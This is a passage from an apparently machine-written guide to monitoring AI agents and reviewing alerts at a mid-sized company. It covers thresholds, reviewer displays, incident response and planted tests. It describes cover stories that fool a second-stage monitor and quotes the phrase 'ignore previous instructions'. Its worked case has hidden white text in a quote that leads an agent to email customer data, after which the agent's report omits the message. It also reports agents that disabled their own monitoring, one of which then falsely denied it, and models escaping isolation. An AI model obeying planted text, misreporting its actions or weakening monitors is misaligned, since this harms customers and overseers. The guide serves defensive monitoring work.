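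An attacker can also try to persuade the second stage. Canale found that direct commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did, such as a note saying the operations team had authorised a suspicious program for an urgent repair. An attacker who could see each verdict and try again got one model to close 56% of the remaining attack cases within eight attempts. At the company of 2,000, the software should therefore disregard a claim in a prompt that the security team has approved a phishing exercise, unless it can confirm the claim elsewhere.

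*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that an alert the second stage closes may get no further review. The operator should therefore calculate recall as the share of abusive cases that reach a person. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of the flagged attacks pass later filters and reach a reviewer.

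### Grouping and ranking alerts

A program can present all alerts about one employee, agent or machine over an hour or a day as a single case, because weak signals are more informative together.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on eight sets of security alerts. It ranked alerts by the number of alerts on the same machine, the variety of rules involved, their severity, their rarity and whether they came at irregular times. In one set with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top 10% of this ranking contained 43 of the true alerts. Ranking by severity alone put only about 29 there.

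Severity describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely the alert is to be true. Variety was the best single signal, probably because a harmless fault often triggers the same rule repeatedly, while a multi-step attack triggers different ones. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, so the ranking may work less well in a real company. The best version also uses alerts from before and after each event, which delays the ranking by half an hour or more.

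Even a good ranking leaves many false alerts. The top 10% in that example still contained about 20 false alerts for each true one. Reviewers can start at the top and stop when their time runs out, but the operator should reserve some reviews for rare, very serious categories, such as an agent deleting backups.

Rankings of whole agent sessions vary just as much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers agents that wrongly report success. When people reviewed the 10% of sessions ranked highest by a simple text classifier, they found 72% of these failures, compared with 13% using the best language model tested. But Abbasi and colleagues found that a similar classifier did no better than chance on a benchmark it had not been trained on, so operators should test such a tool on their own sessions first.

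### Blocking without a reviewer

Software can act on an alert without waiting for a person if a mistake would do little harm. At the lower threshold, the company has 125 false alerts for every true one. If the software holds an agent's email until the user confirms it, and this takes two minutes, the false alarms take up about four hours of staff time for each harmful email. If it suspends an account for a day instead, 125 people lose a day's access for each abuser it stops. Asking for confirmation helps when an agent misbehaves, but it won't stop a user who wants the email to go out.

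Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape from a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm there usually only ends a test, which Anthropic can run again.

Stopping an agent at the first alert requires a much stricter threshold than sending single steps to a reviewer. If 1% of harmless steps raise an alert, about a third of harmless 40-step sessions will contain at least one, and the company will interrupt about 165 of its 500 daily sessions. At 0.05%, it will interrupt about 10. These figures assume that alerts are independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector set to flag 5% of calls and found at least one flag in 59% of sessions, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. The operator should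 therefore measure false alarms per session before letting software stop agents.

### Estimating what the detector misses

Reviewers can look for missed abuse in a random sample of unflagged requests, but finding none doesn't rule it out. If 1% of unflagged requests were abusive, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If reviewers find no abuse in 300 sampled requests, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 1% of all requests are abusive. For the company of 2,000, that would allow up to 500 missed abusive requests a day. The upper limit after *n* sampled requests with no abuse found is about 3 ÷ *n*. To lower this limit to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 requests and find no abuse, which would take 300 working days at 100 requests a day.

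Even that limit is too loose to establish the detector's recall. At 1 in 10,000, the detector could miss five requests a day, and since it catches three, its recall could be as low as 38%. At the higher threshold it actually misses two a day, or 1 in 25,000 unflagged requests, so reviewers would have to read 25,000 on average to find one.

Reviewers can find missed abuse much faster just below the threshold. About 476 requests a day fall between the company's two thresholds, and one of them is abusive. If reviewers read 30 of these a day, they can expect to find one abusive request in about 16 working days. Each one they find represents about 16 abusive requests in this group, because they read one request in 16. The operator still needs a small random sample of everything else, since a new type of abuse may get a very low score.

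A different detector can also rescan old traffic and send reviewers only what it flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

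The first pass of such a search can still leave too much for people to read. In another search, Anthropic narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and then used its own models to examine them. A second detector may also miss the same abuse as the first, especially if both come from the same developer. People can find abuse that both detectors miss by reading a random sample themselves, though it may take months to find a single case.

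## What reviewers need to see to judge well

A reviewer at the company of 2,000 has about five minutes for each alert. An agent session of 100,000 tokens contains roughly 75,000 words, which would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. A label such as "possible data leak" takes a second to read but gives the reviewer no evidence to judge. The operator has to show reviewers something in between, and more information does not always lead to better decisions. In several experiments, people who got more help with checking an AI's work made about as many mistakes as before, and were sometimes more confident in them.

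### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user and displays every step with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

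In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Many participants found the record of steps long and repetitive, and several checked only the final answer.

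Another participant used the agent to order food. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

The second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.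 A flowchart may not show that one step of a reasonable plan went wrong.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The results use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, participants who recognised a wrong answer took 270.8 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 229.6 with the new one. Dividing the 41.2-second difference by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds, then multiplying by the small-sample correction of 0.97, gives a g of about 0.65.

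g = (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted two more right answers with the new display but did not catch more errors. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

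The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a confident reviewer closes a case without asking a colleague. The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

With so few participants, all three effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for time saved and accuracy both include zero. The interval for participants' confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

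### Checking without finding the fault

In a larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, a fault that the supplied automatic tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They were no less confident when they failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases.

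Most of them had made an effort. The table follows the 71 cases from the first extra check to the repair.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came early, when people ran checks that could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example revealed nothing, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

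In five cases, participants had the revealing result in front of them and misread it. A reviewer could likewise misread a mail server's record that lists two messages when the user asked for one. The review software can make the mismatch harder to miss by showing the user's request next to what happened.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the figures don't measure how long a careful check takes. Still, they suggest that a company that allows five minutes per alert may not be giving reviewers enough time.

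Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it is a concern for reviewers whose queue is mostly false alarms. The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% would probably change with a different set of defects.

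### Shortcuts and automation bias

Experienced people take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. They describe four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct
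- skimming the agent's output and explanations for anything that looks odd
- trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well.

The last of these means that developers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked right. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. A third developer estimated that agents are wrong 10% of the time about why they did something, while sounding very confident. Interviews like these show that developers take shortcuts, but they don't measure how many errors get through as a result. Some developers were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code for important systems.

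Mitchell and colleagues link such habits to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The score and the agent's closing message can both sway a reviewer as soon as a case opens. A reviewer who sees the heading "phishing, 0.94" may assume guilt, and one who reads the agent's message that it completed the task as requested may assume innocence. The review software can therefore hide both until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. Earlier research, cited in the next study, found that requiring people to decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce their reliance on it.

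### Summaries and verdicts written by AI

A language model can reduce a 75,000-word session to a paragraph, so an operator with few reviewers will want to use one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's help are useful. They recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its output, or none.

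The most relevant results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure, because an operator would send such cases to a person. The assistant's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, while people without help were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw only the search results and quotes were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement over working without help. This evidence helped when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did not mislead people when it was wrong.

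Adding the reasoning and the verdict increased both the gains and the losses. When the verdict was right, people agreed with it 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people who had no help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the display warned that the assistant could be mistaken. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice and were more accurate without help. The search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and a version with the assistant's verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. An operator should therefore retest its display as its reviewers gain experience.

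Two other experiments support this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that suggested answers from a model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, with no significant gain on the others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people who report illegal content online. Evaluative help, which typically sets out evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, led to better decisions when the AI was wrong, but it did not reliably improve the reasons people wrote down. An employee who appeals against a suspension will want to read the reviewer's reasons, so the operator has to check those separately.

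A summary can also remove the detail a reviewer needs to make a decision. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that softens hateful comments to protect content moderators. One participant couldn't tell from the softened version whether to delete a comment, and immediately opened the original. This is one participant's remark, but the same problem would arise if a summary of an agent session described "a request for help with an email" when the email asked a customer to change a supplier's bank details.

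A summary is most useful as a guide to the record, with each statement linked to the passage that supports it. It should not be the only thing a reviewer reads, and it should not contain a verdict. The operator can also have reviewers judge a few cases a week from the raw record alone, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to step in when it fails.

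### The opposite problem of too little information

Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. It gives no supporting figures, but its procedure suggests this is because customers who opt out lose the human check in the complex cases where software is least certain.

Microsoft's reviewers may not always see enough to judge well. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, they can open only prompts and answers that the monitoring system has flagged. Suppose a user explains in one message that the security team is running a phishing exercise, then asks for the phishing email in the next. If the system flags only the second message, the reviewer can't read the explanation. Under Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, provider staff can't read even the flagged text.

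The table sets out what a reviewer can decide at each level of detail.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can decide | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A risk label and a score | Which case to open first, and whether to take an agreed precaution such as pausing an agent | Whether anything harmful happened, and who caused it |
| One flagged message | Whether the text breaks a rule that depends on content alone, such as a ban on malware | Why the user wanted it, whether the user wrote it or pasted it in, and what happened next |
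| An AI-written summary | What the session seems to have been about, and where to look | Whether the summary left out a step or repeated a false claim by the agent |
| The whole session | What the user asked for, what the agent read and which tools it called | Whether the tools did what the agent reported, and whether this is unusual for the user |
| The whole session and the user's history | Whether the behaviour is a single lapse or part of a pattern | What the user intended, and whether someone else was using the account |

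A label alone is sometimes less useful to a reviewer than it seems. At the company's higher alert threshold, only 3 of 28 daily alerts are abusive, so a reviewer who sees only labels could dismiss every alert and be right 89% of the time while missing all three abusive ones.

An employee's alert history can also mislead reviewers. Someone with four earlier alerts looks suspicious, even if reviewers found all four harmless and the detector is reacting to the vocabulary of that person's job. The history should therefore include the outcome of each earlier case.

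### What content moderation shows about context

The people in the agent and fact-checking experiments were looking for errors. They did not have to decide whether a colleague had broken a rule, and no user was trying to deceive them. Content moderation is closer to a reviewer's work, and researchers have compared moderation judgments made with and without context.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) analysed tweets that the same group of people had labelled as toxic or not toxic in two rounds, three months apart. The labellers saw each tweet alone in the first round and with one to five earlier tweets from the conversation in the second. The label changed for 1,070 tweets (12%), and 81% of those changes were from toxic to not toxic. Many of these tweets contained swear words that friends had used for emphasis.

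One of the researchers then examined every changed label. In 55% of cases, people had needed the context to judge correctly. In 10%, it had misled people who were right the first time. Another 21% were simple mistakes in the first round, and 14% were unclear. Context helped more than five times as often as it misled, though this rests on one person's reading of each case.

Context can make people judge a message more leniently or more harshly. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared judgments of 10,000 posts with and without the post they replied to. Most judgments did not change, and those that did usually became more lenient. But *Toxicity Detection* (2020) reports that the share of comments judged toxic rose from 0.6% to 1.5% when people saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The two groups in that experiment judged different comments,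 which may explain some of the rise. Context can also show that a polite reply is an insult, or that a seemingly harmless request for a supplier's letterhead is part of a fraud.

The label stayed the same with or without context for 88% of the tweets that Anuchitanukul and colleagues analysed, so a moderator can often decide from the flagged text alone. Agent sessions probably depend more on context, because the instruction that explains an action may be 30 steps earlier. A review screen can suit both cases by opening with a short extract that the reviewer can expand.

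In a survey of 110 volunteer Reddit moderators, *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), more than 84% at least sometimes left the review queue to find context. They read the surrounding conversation, looked up the user's history and checked how colleagues had decided earlier cases. Some used the history to distinguish a single lapse, which might deserve a warning, from repeated behaviour that justified a ban. Even moderators with a newer screen that displays some of this information left it to search elsewhere.

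They disagreed about how much of a user's history to consider. One checked whether a user had caused trouble in other communities, while another refused to punish anyone for behaviour elsewhere. An operator should settle this in its rules, or one reviewer will judge an employee on a single session and another on a year of sessions.

Time pressure discourages this kind of search. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports that moderators who spend longer on a difficult case may miss their performance targets, and that standard review tools may not display everything relevant. A reviewer with five minutes may use information that is one click away, but will probably decide without it if they have to request it from another department.

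How the screen presents a case can also affect reviewers' speed. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. Showing them the text of the broken rule did not change their speed, and most looked at it only when in doubt. Highlighting the offending words and labelling what was wrong with them saved 1.3 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. The researchers used explanations that people had written or corrected, with deliberate errors in some, because the best available model was too unreliable. An operator whose software highlights the wrong passage half the time may see no benefit.

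### A case file for each alert

These findings suggest a case file that starts with the evidence, stays short and lets the reviewer open the full record. It has six parts.

1. **The triggering passage.** The file quotes the exact words or tool call that raised the alert, highlighted in their original place. It also identifies their source, since the user, the application, a web page or the model itself may have written them.
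2. **The surrounding steps.** These include the user's original request and the steps just before and after the trigger. A fixed number of steps isn't enough, so the software should also search the whole trace for the file name, address or account involved and show where each first appeared.
3. **The actual effects.** Next to the agent's account of what it did, the file lists what the mail server, database or file server recorded. It should distinguish a contradiction from a missing record, because a server that wasn't logging proves nothing.
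4. **The user's history.** A few lines cover the person's job, usual tools and earlier cases with their outcomes. The text of other sessions stays closed unless a second person approves access.
5. **The rule in question.** The file gives the one rule that may apply and its exceptions, not the whole policy. Experienced reviewers may skip it in clear cases, but they need it to write a reason that the employee can understand.
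6. **The raw records.** Every extract links to the full session, so the reviewer can check whether the software left something out.

Ordinary search can assemble the first three parts. If a language model selected the passages, it might leave out the decisive one, and an attacker could plant text that causes this omission. An AI-written summary can come last, after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

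Reviewers should also be able to answer that there isn't enough information. Without that option, they have to flag or clear a case even when they are unsure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered the option in their second study and found that it was a valid answer in several cases.

If a reviewer has five minutes per case and reads 250 words a minute, a 750-word file takes three minutes to read and leaves two for the decision. That is enough for a simple case, but reviewers need permission to spend half an hour on a complicated one without falling behind on a target.

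Researchers have tested several of these parts separately, but mostly on other tasks. An operator can test the whole file by having its reviewers judge the same past cases, half using the file and half using the plain trace, and comparing their decisions with what investigators later established. It should count missed abuse and false accusations separately, and record the reviewers' confidence, since a display can raise confidence without improving decisions.

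### One case at three levels of information

At the 2,000-person company, a detector flags a marketing employee's agent session. The alert contains a session number, the category "possible unintended data transfer" and a score of 0.91.

With only the label, the reviewer can't tell whether the employee is stealing data, the agent has made a mistake or the department is sending its monthly mailing. The reviewer can pause the agent's outgoing email as a precaution, but any decision about the employee would be a guess.

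Now suppose the reviewer also sees the flagged step and the agent's closing message. In the flagged step, the agent emailed a list of 3,200 customers to an outside address. It later reported that it had sent the printing company the information for the new catalogue, as requested. Marketing does print catalogues and printers do need addresses, so this looks reasonable. The reviewer would probably close the case as harmless, and more confidently than if they had seen only the label.

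The full case file contradicts that story in several places:

- The employee asked the agent to send the printer the number of catalogues needed in each region. The request didn't mention customers' names.
- The outside address first appears in step 9, in a price quote that the agent opened. The quote contains a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to send the full customer list to that address.
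- The mail server recorded two messages. One took the regional totals to the printer's usual address, and the other took the customer list to the address in the quote. The agent's closing message mentions only one.
- The employee has run the same task every month for a year, always with the usual address, and has no earlier cases.

The reviewer can now conclude that the agent followed a planted instruction rather than making an ordinary error, and the evidence does not point to theft by the employee. Seeing only the flagged step, a stricter reviewer might have suspended the employee, and a more trusting one would have let the customer list go out without telling anyone.

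The file doesn't show whether someone at the printing company wrote the hidden line or an intruder altered the quote on its way. It also doesn't rule out that the employee planted the instruction, knowing that the agent would take the blame. To investigate that, the reviewer has to check the raw records to see how the quote reached the agent. If it arrived by email from the printing company, the employee is probably innocent. If the employee uploaded it from a personal laptop ten minutes before the session, the reviewer should find out where that copy came from before ruling anyone out.

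## Acting on findings and testing that monitoring works

The reviewer now knows that a hidden instruction in a price quote led the marketing agent to email 3,200 customers' details to a stranger. Other agents may be reading the same quote. The 2,000-person company should have a written procedure for responding to incidents like this, because a reviewer in a hurry can easily destroy evidence or suspend the wrong account.

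### The response in order

1. Preserve the evidence. The reviewer exempts the session from the 90-day deletion and saves the price quote, the mail server's records and the agent's settings. If the agent runs in a container, the reviewer should pause the container, because deleting it would destroy its memory and temporary files. One button should do all this, since the agent may still be sending data.
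2. Limit or suspend the account or agent. Here the evidence points to the agent, so the reviewer blocks its outgoing email and leaves the employee's account alone. A suspension should end after 24 hours unless a second person renews it.
3. Revoke credentials. A suspended user may still hold a signed credential that works until it expires, unless the gateway checks a list of cancelled ones. The security team should also replace the agent's key and any password in the files it read.
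4. Establish the extent. Someone searches the logs for other sessions that contain the same quote, hidden line or outside address.
5. Notify those affected. They include the customers, the employee who started the session, and the printing company, which may have an intruder of its own.
6. Allow an appeal. Anyone who loses access should receive the rule, the passage that broke it and the name of a person to write to. That person must have had no part in the first decision.
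7. Correct the detector, and fix the cause. The company could remove invisible text from documents before agents read them, and hold any email to an address that the user didn't supply.

OpenAI gives similar advice to customers when its monitoring blocks one of their agents. It tells them to halt further actions, keep the records, and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with the intended work. It also tells them not to let software retry the task automatically. OpenAI warns that its record of a block does not confirm that the agent stopped, so someone has to check the tools' own records.

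For the last step, the company can turn each confirmed case into a test. OpenAI did this with failures observed in its agents, and found that models that improved on the tests also behaved more safely in real use. The company should also add false alarms to its test set. Otherwise, each correction will make the detector send reviewers more harmless cases.

### How a search for other cases can miss one

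Investigators usually start with the systems they believe an incident could have reached, and that belief may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, it came across another set from tests with internet access and found a fourth incident, from January.

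Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. It found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful check on the search, but a search designed around those cases may still miss other kinds of incident.

The 2,000-person company can search all its agent traces from the past 90 days (at most 45,000) for the outside address, instead of guessing which departments received the quote. It should run a separate search for the hidden instruction, because another copy of the quote may contain a different address.

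### Who should hold each power

A reviewer provides oversight only if they have the power to stop the agent in time. If an agent takes a step every 15 seconds and a reviewer who wants to stop it has to wait four hours for another department's reply, the agent will take 960 more steps in the meantime.

| Power | Who can use it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent or hold its tool calls | Any reviewer, or software for actions that can't be undone | A person checks each automatic pause |
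| Suspend an account for 24 hours | Any reviewer | A second person must agree to extend it |
| Revoke keys and passwords | The security employee on call | The key's owner receives notice by phone |
| Stop every agent or the whole model | The reviewer on duty | Restarting needs two people |
| Notify authorities and customers | A named senior manager | The data protection officer and a lawyer advise |
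| Discipline an employee | The personnel department | Reviewers supply evidence but don't choose the penalty |
| Decide an appeal | A manager outside the review team | The employee can see the evidence |
| Change a detector or its threshold | The detector's maintainer | The head of the review team approves, and software records the change |

Reviewers should be able to stop the model without asking first, but using powers that do lasting harm to a person should require more people to agree. Stopping all agents for 15 minutes would delay about 16 sessions if the 500 daily sessions were spread evenly over eight hours. If managers blame reviewers for every such false alarm, reviewers will hesitate when the alarm is real. The company should also practise stopping the agents, since an untested stop button may not work.

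### Legal duties to report

The GDPR requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. Emailing the customer list is a breach even though no employee intended it.

The 72 hours include weekends. If a detector flags the email at 6 pm on Friday and nobody opens the alert until 9 am on Monday, 63 hours have passed. The company could argue that it became aware only on Monday, but the authority may ask why nobody was reading urgent alerts.

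Other duties depend on the organisation. NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, requires many energy companies, hospitals and other important organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the company of 2,000 will normally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident involving its hiring tool. Contracts with customers and insurers may set shorter limits. An employee's failed attempt to get malware from the model will usually trigger none of these duties.

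An operator can also report more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. A self-hosting company could report a fault to the model's developer, who might otherwise never hear of it.

### Apparent child sexual abuse material

Preserving evidence, the usual first step, can be a crime if the evidence is an image of child sexual abuse. Many countries ban possessing, copying or sending such images, including AI-generated ones, and allow only narrow exceptions. Some also ban certain written material. A company's wish to investigate may not be a defence.

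A reviewer who suspects that a file contains such material should stop looking at it and must not take a screenshot, attach the file to a ticket or forward it, even to the company's lawyer. The software should lock the file and keep it out of new backups and detector training data. The reviewer writes down the time, the account and the log entry number, then calls one named person, who contacts the police or the national hotline and asks whether to keep or delete the file. Deleting it immediately could destroy evidence that the police need.

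Under US law, companies that provide certain online services to the public must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve what they reported for a year. An internal chat assistant may fall outside that duty, but the ban on possession still applies. An operator should therefore agree on a procedure for handling such material with a lawyer in each country where it stores logs before its system accepts images.

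Write-once storage and backups may already hold copies of an abuse image by the time anyone notices it. If each uploaded file has its own encryption key, the company can destroy that key without losing the rest of that day's log. A company whose staff don't need to upload images can turn uploads off. Nobody should test image detection with real abuse material. The operator can instead add the hash of an ordinary photograph to the detector's list and upload that photograph.

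### Agents need no rights over their monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during ordinary programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may have pursued their tasks too persistently, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring.

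Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that one monitor kept recording problems while nobody received its alerts. In the other case, the agent had been warned never to disable the monitor, so a written instruction is not a dependable safeguard. Neither case was rated severe enough to call in OpenAI's security team immediately, and no software stopped either agent.

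Whatever their reasons, the agents could do this only because they were able to change the monitoring. At the company of 2,000, no agent should have an account on the gateway, the detectors, the log storage or the alert system. An agent may draft a change to monitoring software in a separate copy, but a member of the monitoring team should review and install it. The tests of the monitoring need the same protection, or an agent could change a test to match its own mistake.

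OpenAI has also seen agents start new programs with monitoring switched off. The firewall rule that lets only the gateway reach the inference server helps with this, because any program an agent starts must go through the gateway to use the company's model, whatever settings the agent gave it.

Permissions don't protect a monitor from an agent that exploits a software flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The monitor should therefore run on separate machines with separate administrator accounts. The company should also rate any weakening of its monitoring at the highest severity, even if it finds no other damage, because it can't know what the monitor would have caught.

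### Planting harmless test cases

A week without alerts may mean that nobody abused the model or that the monitoring failed. To tell the difference, an operator can plant harmless cases that should trigger an alert. For example, a test agent can email a list of invented customers to an outside address that the company secretly owns.

The company of 2,000 needs two kinds of test. One is a live test of the whole process, from the gateway to a reviewer's decision. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, but one person outside the team should keep a list so that nobody reports an invented breach to the authorities. The test accounts need some weeks of ordinary traffic first, because reviewers would soon recognise accounts with no history.

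Live tests take up reviewers' time, so the company can run only a few. To measure recall, it can run the detector on a larger set of 100 realistic cases without sending alerts. At the company's threshold, the detector should catch about 60. But a detector with a true recall of 60% would, by chance, catch fewer than 60 in almost half of these tests. If the pass mark is 52, that detector will fail only about 4% of the time, while one whose recall has dropped to 40% will pass about 1% of the time.

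The share of abuse that monitoring stops depends on review and enforcement as well as the detector's recall. If the detector catches 60% of cases, reviewers open 95% of those in time and judge 90% of the opened cases correctly, and suspension works in 98% of the correctly judged cases, the whole process stops about 50% of cases.

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 50%

The company would then stop about half of the abusive cases in time, even though each later step works at least 90% of the time. The operator should also record the delay at each step, since a slow alert and a slow reviewer need different fixes. For comparison with the delay at the first step, AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an internal monitor that assesses agent sessions within 30 minutes.

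Planted cases measure recall only for methods that someone at the company thought of, so they can't replace the random sample of unflagged requests.

### Finding traffic that nobody logged

Every day, the operator should compare the requests the gateway forwarded with those the inference server received. If the gateway forwarded 50,000 and the server received 50,400, someone may have bypassed the gateway 400 times. Retries after a timeout or an administrator's tests can also explain a difference.

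The operator should match request IDs between the gateway and the server instead of comparing only totals. If 300 requests bypassed the gateway and another 300 failed on their way to the server, the totals would be equal, but matching IDs would reveal both groups. An operator that has only totals must allow for server restarts, which reset vLLM's counters to zero.

A percentage is a poor pass mark for this comparison, because all the unlogged requests could come from the same intruder. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of its internal agent traffic. At the company of 2,000, 99.9% coverage would leave 50 requests a day unlogged. The company should instead require an explanation for every unmatched request within one working day. It also has to keep scanning for unknown model servers, since the comparison covers only the servers on its list.

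### Noticing when monitoring stops

It is normal to have no traffic at three in the morning, so an alert triggered by a gap in the log will either come late or be a false alarm. The gateway's operator can instead run a small program that sends a test request every five minutes, and have a separate machine raise an alert if the matching log entry doesn't arrive.

An ordinary test request can miss a partial failure. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors' chats were off for eleven months before anyone noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Flagged chats were neither blocked nor logged during that time, but a harmless test message might still have appeared in the log as usual. The test should include a request that the detector has to flag at least once a day. It should also use every route to the model, including chat, agents and any group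 of users with its own settings.

The separate machine can compute a hash of the monitoring settings every five minutes and alert the security team if the hash changes without an approved request. The hash should cover detector thresholds, retention periods and the list of people who receive alerts. Tamper-evident logs protect only entries already written, so they don't detect a logger that someone has switched off.

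### Testing again after a change of model

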